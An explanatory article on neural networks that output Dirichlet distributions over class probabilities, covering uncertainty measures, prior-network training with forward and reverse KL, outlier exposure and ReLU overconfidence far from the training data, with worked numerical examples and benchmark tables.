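# Neural networks that output distributions over predictions, for uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection

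## Why one predicted probability is not enough

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and outputs one probability for each class it can recognise. These probabilities give some idea of how uncertain the prediction is, but very little idea of how much training data supports it, which matters most when the input is unlike anything in that data. Since 2018, researchers have developed networks that output a second-order distribution for each input, which is a probability distribution over the possible vectors of class probabilities. The wider this distribution is, the less certain the network is about which class probabilities are right.

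Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, proposed the prior network, which is trained to output a narrow distribution on familiar inputs and a wide one on unfamiliar inputs. The same year, Sensoy and colleagues proposed the evidential network, which has the same kind of output but usually trains on familiar data alone. Both are attractive largely because they need less computation than older methods, which require many runs or many networks. One run of one network yields both the prediction and a measure of how far to trust it. A medical system can use this measure to flag doubtful diagnoses, so that a doctor can step in before anyone acts on them. The measure can also help identify which new examples are worth the expense of labelling.

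### One third each

Take a classifier for three species of flower. Its last layer produces three numbers z₁, z₂ and z₃, called logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Suppose a network gives a flower a probability of one third for each of three species. The species may overlap in that region, with plenty of similar flowers in the training set under all three labels. The equal split is then correct and well supported, and more flowers of the same sort would not change it. Alternatively, the flower's measurements may be unlike any in the training set, and the equal split may reflect only a lack of evidence favouring one species. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) describes the two-class version of this problem and points out that the output alone cannot show which explanation is right.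 The distinction matters because overlap calls for another kind of measurement, while an unfamiliar flower calls for more labelled examples or a botanist.

A classifier often gives one class a much higher probability than the others even when the input is unfamiliar. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of MNIST handwritten digits, and the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

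The task in that experiment is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the name. Their baseline detector uses the largest softmax probability as its uncertainty score and treats low values as a sign that the input may be OOD.

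The usual metric for such a score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. The softmax baseline could therefore reach 90% on the noise images, despite an average confidence of 91% on them, because its confidence was usually even higher on real digits. OOD inputs are harder to detect when they are close to the training data. With a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, Hendrycks and Gimpel got an AUROC of 80% on tweets and only 61% on weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

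AUROC does not account for how rare OOD inputs are, as Hendrycks and Gimpel warn, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector that catches 95% of OOD inputs and flags 5% of familiar ones raises more than fifty false alarms for each true one. For this reason, many papers also report performance at a specific threshold. For instance, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports how many OOD images are accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images.

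### Three sources of doubt

Malinin and Gales divide the uncertainty in a prediction by its source. Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from overlapping classes, noisy measurements or wrong labels, and more examples of the same kind do not remove it. Model uncertainty is doubt about which network parameters fit the training data, and it shrinks as the data grow. Distributional uncertainty arises when an input is unlike the training data. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty from lack of knowledge, and it includes both model and distributional uncertainty. Older Bayesian accounts treat an unfamiliar input as one more cause of model uncertainty, whereas Malinin and Gales proposed giving it its own category.

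These boundaries are less firm than the definitions suggest. Data uncertainty is irreducible only for a fixed problem. As *JUCAL* (2026) notes, measuring an additional feature of each input can reduce it. For example, two species that overlap in petal size may be easy to tell apart by scent. *Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale, 2026), a set of summer school slides, gives another example. It lists 36 numbers beginning 116, 304, 194, 341, and asks for the 37th. Each number is the previous one times 237, modulo 971, so the 37th is 74 and no chance is involved. But the list looks random, and a learner without this rule could reasonably attribute all of its uncertainty to chance. It is impossible to tell how much of the uncertainty is in the data without knowing how the data are generated.

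### A cloud of predictions

With three classes, every possible vector of class probabilities is a point in a triangle. Each corner gives one class a probability of 1, and the centre gives each class one third. The probability simplex generalizes this triangle to any number of classes. An ordinary classifier outputs a single point in the simplex for each input.

A Bayesian neural network gets more than one point by refusing to commit to one set of parameters. It starts from a prior distribution over the parameters θ and updates it on the training data D, which gives a posterior p(θ | D). The prediction for an input x averages over that posterior:

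P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Each draw of θ produces one point on the simplex, and many draws produce a cloud. If the cloud is tight and in the centre, all the plausible networks predict that the classes are equally likely. If it is scattered, networks that fit the training data about equally well give different predictions for this input. Both clouds can have the same average, one third for each class, so the spread is needed to distinguish them.

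Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network of realistic size, so practitioners approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly at prediction time, switching off random units on each run. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and treats each network's output as a sample. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still call ensembles the de facto gold standard. The common explanation is that dropout and similar approximations stay near a single solution, while separately trained networks reach different ones. An ensemble of five networks, a common size, needs five times the training, memory and computation of a single network. There is also no guarantee that the sampled outputs will differ where they should. Malinin and Gales argue that for networks with tens of millions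 of parameters, it is hard to choose a prior and an approximation that make the members disagree far from the training data.

Their alternative is to let a single network output the cloud directly, as a distribution over the points μ of the simplex. That adds a layer to the formula:

P(y | x, D) = ∫∫ P(y | μ) p(μ | x, θ) p(θ | D) dμ dθ

P(y | μ) now represents the data uncertainty, p(μ | x, θ) the distributional uncertainty and p(θ | D) the model uncertainty. In practice Malinin and Gales, like most who followed them, keep only one trained set of parameters, which removes the integral over θ and the usual Bayesian way to estimate model uncertainty. The network's output should still take a different shape for each situation: a sharp peak at a corner of the triangle for a clear case, a sharp peak in the centre where classes are known to overlap, and an even spread over the whole triangle for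 an unfamiliar input.

Ulmer and colleagues used the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of flowers from three species, to compare an ensemble of 50 networks, a dropout model with 50 predictions and a single network that outputs a distribution over class probabilities. At a point far from all three clusters of flowers, the ensemble and the dropout model still favoured two of the species, though their predictions were more scattered than elsewhere. The single network spread its distribution almost evenly over the triangle of possible class probabilities. The comparison covers only three test points, and they caution in the same survey that ordinary training gives a network no incentive to produce these ideal shapes.

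### The Dirichlet distribution

To output a distribution, a network needs a formula with a manageable number of parameters. Nearly all of this work on classification uses the Dirichlet, which has one positive concentration parameter αₖ for each of the K classes. Its density at the point μ = (μ₁, μ₂, …) is

Dir(μ; α) = [Γ(α₀) / ∏ₖ Γ(αₖ)] × ∏ₖ μₖ^(αₖ − 1), where α₀ = Σₖ αₖ

The symbol Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and the bracketed term makes the total probability equal one. The mean, mₖ = αₖ / α₀, is the ordinary prediction for class k. The sum α₀ is the precision, and a larger α₀ means the distribution is more tightly concentrated around its mean.

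The parameters behave like counts. If we start from Dir(1,1,1), which is flat over the triangle, and observe Nₖ examples of each class k, Bayes' rule adds Nₖ to αₖ. Thirty-three examples of each class turn the flat distribution into Dir(34,34,34), and ninety-nine examples of class one turn it into Dir(100,1,1). In evidential networks, "evidence" refers to these counts, although a network computes its parameters from the input instead of counting examples.

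The variance of a single class probability is mₖ(1 − mₖ) / (α₀ + 1). Dir(1,1,1) and Dir(34,34,34) both give each class a mean probability of one third. Under Dir(1,1,1), each probability has a standard deviation of about 0.24, so the estimate of one third is hardly more than a guess. Under Dir(34,34,34), the standard deviation is only about 0.05.

An ordinary classifier almost produces a Dirichlet already. Malinin and Gales set αₖ = exp(zₖ), which makes the Dirichlet's mean exactly the softmax output. Logits of (0, 0, 0) then give Dir(1,1,1), and logits of about (3.53, 3.53, 3.53) give Dir(34,34,34). Softmax maps both to one third for each class, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies all the αₖ by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged. The standard training loss depends only on these ratios, so it does not constrain the precision, and making the precision meaningful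 requires a different loss.

### Four measures on three distributions

A detector needs a single number, and there are several ways to compute one from a Dirichlet distribution. These methods build on entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats.

Total entropy is the entropy of the mean prediction:

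H = −Σₖ mₖ ln mₖ

Expected entropy takes the entropy at each point of the simplex and averages it over the Dirichlet. Researchers read it as the measure of data uncertainty, since at any fixed point the class probabilities are settled and only chance remains. Ulmer and colleagues give its closed form,

E = Σₖ mₖ [ψ(α₀ + 1) − ψ(αₖ + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. For whole numbers the difference of two digamma values is just a sum of fractions. For Dir(1,1,1) each bracket is ψ(4) − ψ(2) = 1/2 + 1/3, so E = 0.833.

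Mutual information is the difference between the two, I = H − E. It measures how much an observer would learn about which point of the simplex is correct from seeing the class label. It is close to zero when the distribution is already a narrow peak.

Differential entropy skips the class labels and measures the spread of the Dirichlet density itself:

h = ln B(α) + (α₀ − K) ψ(α₀) − Σₖ (αₖ − 1) ψ(αₖ), where B(α) = ∏ₖ Γ(αₖ) / Γ(α₀)

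Differential entropy can be negative, unlike the entropy of a distribution over classes, and only comparisons between its values matter. The flat distribution has the highest differential entropy of any distribution on the simplex. For three classes, the simplex is a triangle with an area of one half in the coordinates μ₁ and μ₂, so the maximum is ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69.

Here are the results for a clear case, for known overlap and for an unfamiliar input, in nats:

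| Output | Mean prediction | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(100,1,1), clear case | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.008 | −7.25 |
| Dir(34,34,34), overlap | one third each | 1.099 | 1.089 | 0.010 | −3.45 |
| Dir(1,1,1), unfamiliar | one third each | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 | −0.69 |

Total entropy is 1.099 for both the overlap and the unfamiliar input, so no threshold on it can separate them. The values match because total entropy depends only on the mean of the Dirichlet, which is the same for both inputs. Mutual information is about 27 times larger for the unfamiliar input than for the overlap, and differential entropy is also higher, at −0.69 compared with −3.45. If the clear case and the overlap are treated as the familiar inputs and ties count half, total entropy has an AUROC of 75% on this tiny test, while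 mutual information and differential entropy both have an AUROC of 100%.

Differential entropy measures more than unfamiliarity, though. Dir(100,1,1) and Dir(34,34,34) have the same precision, 102, but their differential entropies differ by almost four nats because a peak in a corner is tighter than one in the centre. The expected entropy of 0.833 for the flat distribution is also somewhat suspect. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that under complete ignorance the true data uncertainty could be anything from zero to the maximum. Averaging over all these possibilities therefore gives a number that looks like an estimate but is based on no information.

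### The measures on real outputs

Malinin and Gales tested whether trained networks reproduce the pattern. They generated points from three bell-shaped clusters, one per class, and trained a prior network with 50 hidden units on these points and on OOD examples. When the clusters were separate, total entropy and differential entropy were both low on the data and high elsewhere. When the clusters overlapped heavily, total entropy was high both in the overlap and far from the data, but differential entropy stayed low over the whole region of the data and rose outside it.

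The second test used MNIST digits as the familiar inputs and Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, as the OOD inputs. On clean images, every measure had an AUROC near 100%. The test was then repeated with strong noise added to the images in both training and testing, which made the digits hard to tell apart. The AUROC for an ordinary network's entropy fell from 98.8% to 58.4%, while the prior network's differential entropy stayed at 99.8%. The prior network's mutual information fell to 22.3%, far worse than guessing, because it was higher for the familiar digit than for the Omniglot character in most pairs.

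The three-way example does not show such a failure, but the formulas allow one. In Dir(0.1,0.1,0.1), the parameters are below one, so the density piles up at the corners. Each draw is then likely to strongly favour one class, but which class varies from draw to draw. The mean is again one third each. Mutual information is 0.84, more than three times its value for the flat distribution, while differential entropy drops to about −13. If noise pushed the digits' outputs towards this shape and the OOD inputs stayed near the flat one, mutual information would wrongly rank the digits as more uncertain, while differential entropy would rank the two correctly. It is a guess whether this happened in the MNIST test. The possibility suggests that the measure should suit the shape used as the training target for unfamiliar inputs, and differential entropy is the natural match for a flat target.

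Wimmer and colleagues had made the general point as an objection to mutual information. They argued that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest at the flat distribution, which represents knowing nothing, and mutual information is not. This requirement no longer appears in the list given in the 2026 slides, even though two of the three lecturers who produced them are Wimmer's co-authors. *probly* (2026) still describes the split into expected entropy and mutual information as standard practice, alongside newer measures based on variances, distances or other scoring rules.

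Benchmark results have not supported the theory either. According to *Position* (2026), experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in 2024 found that measures of data uncertainty detected OOD inputs better than measures of epistemic uncertainty did. This can happen because the classes in popular image datasets are distinct, as Malinin and Gales noted of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Familiar images therefore have little entropy of any kind, and almost any uncertainty indicates an OOD input. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty matters when familiar inputs are themselves ambiguous, but results are worse in that case. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites 2025 work by Tomov and colleagues in which existing estimators of mutual information performed almost randomly once the data uncertainty was more than trivial.

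*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two labels cannot cover all the distinct quantities that people want them to describe. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) reports that other researchers consider the distinction sound but particular formulas for it flawed. It proposes deriving the measures mathematically from a chosen model and loss function instead of choosing them by argument. The logarithmic loss gives total entropy, expected entropy and mutual information.

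Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in another paper titled *Position*, describe a problem that no choice of formula fixes. If a network is too simple to capture the true boundary between two classes, it will give roughly the same wrong probabilities near that boundary however often it is retrained. The spread across retrained networks stays small, so the measured epistemic uncertainty is too low, and the error is wrongly counted as data uncertainty.

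## Training a prior network with known outliers

A prior network can have the same layers as an ordinary classifier and take its concentration parameters from the logits, αₖ = exp(zₖ). Only the training differs. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y:

−ln(αᵧ / α₀)

Because this depends only on a ratio, it leaves the precision wherever the starting values and the optimiser happen to put it.

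Malinin (2019) explains in *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning with application to Spoken Language Assessment* that each label is a draw from the class probabilities, whereas the network has to learn a distribution over those probabilities. A single draw contains no information about how concentrated that distribution should be, so the designer of a prior network has to supply this information by choosing a target Dirichlet for every training example.

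### A sharp target and a flat one

For a labelled example, the target has a concentration parameter of β + 1 for the correct class and 1 for every other class. With three classes and β = 100, an example of class one has the target Dir(101,1,1), which gives that class a mean probability of 98%. The network also trains on an outlier set of examples from another source. For these examples, β is zero, so the target is the flat distribution Dir(1,1,1).

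The loss has one part for each kind of example:

L = average of D(target, output) over the labelled data + γ × average of D(target, output) over the outlier set

The weight γ sets how much the outliers count, and D measures how far the network's Dirichlet is from its target. Malinin and Gales used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL[p ‖ q] = ∫ p(μ) ln [p(μ) / q(μ)] dμ

The KL divergence between p and q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. For two Dirichlets, it has an exact formula in terms of gamma and digamma functions, so it can be computed during training without sampling.

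Their 2018 version specified the sharp target slightly differently. They fixed its precision at 1,000 for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They then moved a little probability from the correct class to the others, because a target with all the probability on one class is very hard to fit.

Malinin's thesis interprets β as the number of times the correct class has been observed. The sharp target is the distribution Bayes' rule would give after starting from a flat distribution and making those β observations. But a training photograph normally has one label, so with β = 100 the other 99 observations are assumed. If the network then outputs a precision of 103 for a familiar image, this mostly reflects the designer's choice of β. With β = 1,000, the same photographs and labels would produce a precision about ten times higher. The precision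 can still rank inputs by familiarity, but its absolute value does not measure evidence.

Malinin concedes in a footnote that "Posterior Network" would have been a better name. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which accepted the 2018 paper, wrote that the method had very little to do with Bayes once it used a single set of network parameters. The same reviewer objected that the paper gave no reason for weighting the two parts of the loss equally.

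Malinin and Gales generated outliers for MNIST with factor analysis, which describes each digit image by 50 hidden factors. They made the factors vary more than they do in real digits, which produced images around the edge of the region the training digits occupy. For photographs, they took the outliers from another dataset. The CIFAR-10 network used CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs of a hundred other kinds of object.

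### Two equally likely classes

The KL divergence is not symmetric, and the 2018 loss used the forward version, KL[target ‖ output]. In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2019) argued that this had been a mistake and switched to the reverse version, KL[output ‖ target]. If every input has one clear label, both versions are minimized when the output equals the target, but their best outputs differ when similar inputs have different labels.

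Suppose that, in some region, half of the examples belong to class one, half to class two and none to class three. With β = 100, half of the targets are Dir(101,1,1) and half are Dir(1,101,1). The network cannot distinguish the two groups, so it has to give one output for both. A sensible output would be a narrow peak midway between the first two corners of the triangle.

Under forward KL, the part of the loss that depends on the output q is −∫ p(μ) ln q(μ) dμ, where p is the target. This is linear in p, so averaging the loss over the two groups is the same as averaging their targets. The network is in effect fitting a single Dirichlet to the mixture

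½ Dir(101,1,1) + ½ Dir(1,101,1)

which has one peak in each of two corners and almost nothing between them. Forward KL heavily penalises an output that has low density where the target has high density, and the sensible peak in the middle has almost no density in either corner. Its loss is about 190 nats worse than that of the best fit, and it does worse than even the flat distribution.

The best fit matches the average of ln μₖ under the mixture for each class k, which gives three equations:

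ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀) = average of ln μₖ

The right-hand sides are −2.61 for the first two classes and −5.21 for the third. The solution is approximately Dir(0.28, 0.28, 0.17), with a precision of only about 0.7. Because all the parameters are below one, the density concentrates in the corners, including the third. The mean prediction gives 23% to the third class, which never occurs.

Reverse KL averages something else. The part of the loss that involves the target is now −∫ q(μ) ln p(μ) dμ, which is linear in the logarithm of p. Up to constants, the logarithms of the two target densities are 100 ln μ₁ and 100 ln μ₂, and their average is

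50 ln μ₁ + 50 ln μ₂

This is the logarithm of Dir(51,51,1), again up to a constant. In general, reverse KL averages the targets' concentration parameters, weighted by how often each label occurs. The result is always an ordinary Dirichlet with the intended precision, here 103, and a mean close to the true class frequencies.

The following table compares the two answers with the flat target for outliers. Entropies and mutual information are in nats.

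| Output | Precision | Mean prediction | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL on the overlap: Dir(0.28, 0.28, 0.17) | 0.7 | 0.39, 0.39, 0.23 | 0.62 | −4.3 |
| Reverse KL on the overlap: Dir(51,51,1) | 103 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 0.009 | −5.2 |
| Outliers under either loss: Dir(1,1,1) | 3 | one third each | 0.265 | −0.7 |

With forward KL, inputs where classes overlap have lower precision and higher mutual information than the outliers. Both measures would therefore rank a familiar but ambiguous input as stranger than an unfamiliar one. Differential entropy still ranks them correctly, because a density concentrated in the corners of the simplex is far from flat. With reverse KL, all three measures rank the outliers as more uncertain.

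This also happens when the classes overlap unevenly. If 90% of labels are class one and 10% are class two, the best fit under forward KL has a precision of only about 1.4, less than half that of the flat distribution. Reverse KL gives Dir(91, 11, 1), which has a precision of 103.

This may explain why mutual information failed and differential entropy did not in the 2018 test on noisy MNIST digits. Strong noise makes the digit classes overlap, so training on forward KL would push the network's outputs for noisy digits towards the corners of the simplex, and the MNIST network had no other loss to correct this. This is an inference, because Malinin and Gales reported AUROCs but not the concentration parameters.

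### What reverse KL rewards

For one input, the reverse loss can be written as

KL[output ‖ target] = β Σₖ pₖ [ψ(α₀) − ψ(αₖ)] − h(α) + constant

where pₖ is the fraction of labels in class k and h is the differential entropy of the output. For large values the digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm, so the sum is close to ordinary cross-entropy. The small difference between the two favours larger concentration parameters. On its own, the sum would push the precision up without limit, and the differential entropy term, which rewards a wide distribution, holds it back. The two balance at a precision of β plus the number of classes.

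For outliers β is zero, and only −h(α) is left. Training on them just means making the output as spread out as possible.

The formula also suggests why reverse KL can need a different weighting. The factor β, which is 100 or 1,000, appears only in the labelled part of the loss. In Malinin's thesis, which used a β of 1,000 for experiments with artificial data, the forward loss worked with equal weights, but the reverse loss needed ten times as much weight on the outliers.

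Those experiments reused the three-cluster design of the 2018 paper, with outliers in a thin shell around the data. When the clusters overlapped heavily, the forward-KL network estimated roughly the same data uncertainty throughout the familiar region, and its mutual information was higher along the class boundaries than outside the data. The reverse-KL network estimated the highest data uncertainty where the classes overlapped, and its mutual information was low throughout the familiar region and high outside it. The worked example predicts this pattern.

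Differential entropy was low on the data and high outside it under both forward and reverse KL. With reverse KL, it also rose where the classes overlapped, so Malinin and Gales concluded that it behaves more like a measure of total uncertainty in that case. A user who switches from forward to reverse KL may therefore also have to change the uncertainty score from differential entropy to mutual information.

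### Results on photographs, 2018 and 2019

Both papers trained VGG-16 networks to classify CIFAR-10 and then tested how well they detected images from three other sources: SVHN (house numbers), LSUN (scenes) and TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object). All the prior networks used CIFAR-100 as their outlier set. The table shows the classification error on CIFAR-10 and the AUROC for each source, in percent. The 2018 scores use total entropy for the ordinary network and dropout, and differential entropy for the prior network. The 2019 scores all use mutual information.

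| Network | Error | SVHN | LSUN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, 2018 | 8.0 | 90.8 | 91.4 | 88.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 2018 | 8.0 | 90.6 | 90.9 | 89.2 |
| Prior network, forward KL plus cross-entropy, 2018 | 8.5 | 98.5 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| Ensemble of five networks, 2019 | 6.6 | 89.5 | 93.2 | 90.3 |
| Prior network, forward KL alone, 2019 | 14.7 | 97.8 | 91.6 | 92.4 |
| Prior network, reverse KL alone, 2019 | 7.5 | 98.2 | 95.7 | 95.7 |

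The prior networks were clearly better than the ensemble at detecting SVHN and TinyImageNet, and each was a single network. The ensemble had the lowest classification error. Because the ensemble was trained without an outlier set, the comparison does not show that a Dirichlet output is better than an ensemble when both are trained on the same data.

Reverse KL cut the classification error from 14.7% to 7.5%, but the practical difference between the two papers is smaller. In 2018, Malinin and Gales had already kept the error at 8.5% on CIFAR-10 by adding ordinary cross-entropy to the forward loss. Reverse KL mainly made that addition unnecessary. The theory does not fully explain forward KL's high error. In the worked example, forward KL distorts the probabilities but still ranks the most common class first, so a model that fit the loss exactly would not make more mistakes. Some of the extra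 error may come from the difficulty of optimising the loss.

The gains in detection were also uneven. On SVHN, the two versions from 2019 differ by 0.4 points, less than the spread across five training runs. The three-to-four-point differences on LSUN and TinyImageNet are more convincing. Reverse KL also allowed training on more classes. Networks trained with it had error rates of 28.1% on CIFAR-100 and 40.3% on TinyImageNet, both slightly lower than those of ordinary networks. Malinin and Gales give no forward-KL results for either dataset.

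Detecting mistakes is a different task from detecting unfamiliar images, since many mistakes involve familiar images that are hard to classify. In the 2018 paper's test of detecting wrong predictions on CIFAR-10, the prior network's largest class probability had an AUROC of 92.2%, about the same as the ordinary network's 92.4%. Differential entropy did worse, at 90.9%.

The results in the 2018 appendix also depend on how "unfamiliar" is defined. The MNIST network detected digits from another collection, Semeion, with an AUROC of 99.7%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary network. The Semeion images differ from MNIST mainly in having no empty border around the digit. It is debatable whether a digit reader should reject them, because a person could read them easily. Another NIPS reviewer made the general point that a speech recogniser might count an unknown language, an unknown word or a new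 kind of background noise as OOD, depending on its purpose.

### Overlap is still a problem

Nandy, Hsu and Lee trained both kinds of prior network in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (2020). Their forward-KL network for CIFAR-10 matched the worked example closely. With TinyImageNet as the OOD set, AUROC was 93.7% for differential entropy but only 73.3% for mutual information and 71.3% for precision. Malinin and Gales had reported 92.4% for mutual information with the same type of network and the same outlier set, so the size of the failure seems to depend on details of training.

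Both prior networks were also less accurate than an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, Nandy and colleagues got 88.3% with forward KL, 90.6% with reverse KL and 94.1% with an ordinary classifier. They could not train the two prior networks with the optimiser they used for their other networks, which may explain part of the gap.

Their main objection is that reverse KL reduces the problem of overlap without removing it. The loss gives each input a fixed amount of concentration, β, and divides it among the classes that overlap. With three classes and β = 100, an image that could equally well belong to either of two classes has the target Dir(51,51,1). The flat target for outliers, Dir(1,1,1), has about 30 times as much mutual information. With a hundred classes and the same β, an image that could equally well belong to any of them gets only one extra unit per class, so its target is Dir(2,2,…,2),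 while the outlier target is Dir(1,1,…,1). The mutual information is then 0.23 for the ambiguous image and 0.42 for the outlier, which is less than twice as much.

A hundred equally likely classes is an extreme case, but there is some sign of the effect in practice. In the reverse-KL network for CIFAR-10, mutual information separated wrong predictions from correct ones with an AUROC of 88.7%, nearly as well as the largest class probability (89.6%). Nandy and colleagues take this as evidence that the network gives flatter distributions to familiar images that are hard to classify. Alternatively, the hard images may be less typical of the training data, in which case some of the extra spread is appropriate.

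Their remedy is to change the target for outliers. They train the mean with cross-entropy, using the correct label for familiar images and equal probabilities for outliers. A separate term controls the precision:

−(λ / K) Σₖ sigmoid(zₖ)

The sigmoid function maps each logit to between 0 and 1, so no single logit can dominate the loss. λ is positive for familiar images, which pushes the logits up and makes the concentration parameters large. For outliers, λ can be negative, which pushes the logits below zero and the concentration parameters below one. The density then concentrates in the corners, as in Dir(0.1,0.1,0.1).

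This is the same kind of shape that forward KL produces by accident for overlapping classes, but Nandy and colleagues reserve it for outliers. An ambiguous familiar image may still get a fairly flat distribution, which no longer resembles the target for outliers. Mutual information is very high when the distribution is concentrated in the corners, so it becomes the right score to use. Differential entropy becomes useless on its own. With this target, its AUROC for detecting TinyImageNet with a CIFAR-10 network was 6.0%, because the outliers had the sharpest distributions.

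### How much of the gain comes from the outliers

A prior network differs from an ordinary classifier in that it outputs a second-order distribution and is trained on outliers. The 2018 results on SVHN suggest that training on outliers matters more. Differential entropy had an AUROC of 98.5%, and the same network's largest class probability, which any classifier provides, had 98.1%. Almost all of the improvement over the ordinary network was therefore available without using the shape of the Dirichlet.

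In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) applied the same method to an ordinary softmax classifier. They continued training an existing network with cross-entropy on the labelled images, and added a second loss term that pushes its predictions on outliers toward equal class probabilities. For CIFAR-10, they took the outliers from a collection of 80 million small web images, after removing the CIFAR images. The AUROC of the largest class probability, averaged over a range of OOD test sets, rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100.

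Nandy and colleagues compared the methods using the same outlier sets. Their loss suits this comparison because it reduces to outlier exposure when both values of λ are zero. The table gives AUROCs in percent, computed from the largest class probability for the first two rows and from mutual information for the rest. The OOD images came from TinyImageNet for the two CIFAR networks and from CIFAR-10 for the TinyImageNet network.

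| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.9 | 68.8 | 76.9 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.2 | 89.5 | 91.3 |
| Prior network, reverse KL | 97.8 | 83.8 | 82.8 |
| Nandy and colleagues, flatter output for outliers | 98.0 | 92.2 | 99.7 |
| Nandy and colleagues, corner-heavy output for outliers | 99.0 | 94.5 | 99.9 |

On CIFAR-10, every method that used outliers did about equally well. With more classes, the reverse-KL prior network was clearly worse than outlier exposure. In the last two rows, which show the CIFAR-100 network with the corner-heavy target, the largest class probability had an AUROC of 89.2%, about the same as outlier exposure, while mutual information had 94.5%. The extra five points come from information that a softmax output discards. Controlling the precision of a second-order distribution can therefore help when there are many classes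 that are hard to tell apart, but the reverse-KL loss did not achieve this.

Nandy and colleagues also trained a separate network only to distinguish familiar images from outliers, without classifying the familiar ones. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, this detector had an AUROC of 99.0% on TinyImageNet, equal to their best prior network. On STL-10, another set of photographs, the detector scored 93.7% and the prior network 85.3%. The detector's success evidently depended on which outliers it had seen. When they swapped the two datasets, leaving only ten kinds of object in the outlier set, its AUROC on TinyImageNet fell to 84.8%, ten points below the prior network's. On images of textures, the detector scored 65.4% and the prior network 85.2%.

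Prior networks have the same weakness to some degree. The reverse-KL network that Malinin and Gales trained on CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet as its outlier set, detected LSUN scenes perfectly but had an AUROC of only 57.8% on CIFAR-10. They attributed the low score partly to the choice of outliers. Gillis and Trappenberg still say the method's effectiveness depends on how well the outlier set represents the unfamiliar inputs the network sees later.

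## What the network says far from its training data

A loss function constrains a network's output only at the inputs in its training set. For a prior network, these are the labelled examples, which have a sharp target, and the outliers, which have a flat one. At every other input, the concentration parameters depend on how the network extrapolates. In the most common kind of network, the output usually sharpens again with distance beyond the outliers, although the designer hopes it will stay flat.

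### Confidence grows with distance

The image classifiers in this literature mostly use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the input values.

Because the regions are convex, a ray from the origin cannot leave one and re-enter it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually reaches one that it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate along the ray.

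Suppose the logits for three classes on this last stretch are 0.5t, 0 and −0.5t, where t is the distance travelled. With αₖ = exp(zₖ), the outputs are as follows.

| t | Output | Precision | Largest class probability | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dir(1, 1, 1) | 3 | 33% | 0.265 |
| 2 | Dir(2.7, 1, 0.37) | 4 | 67% | 0.18 |
| 10 | Dir(148, 1, 0.007) | 149 | 99.3% | 0.003 |
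| 20 | Dir(22026, 1, 0.00005) | 22,000 | 99.995% | 0.00002 |

At t = 0 the output is exactly the flat target for an outlier. By t = 10 the precision is higher than the 103 that a familiar image should have when β = 100. At t = 20 it is more than two hundred times that value, even though the input is farther from the data.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, in almost every direction, the softmax probability of one class approaches 1 as the input moves outward. The proof assumes that no two classes' logits have identical weights in the same linear region, and ordinary training does not push them to be identical. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, does not prevent this, because the gap between the largest logit and the others still grows without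 limit.

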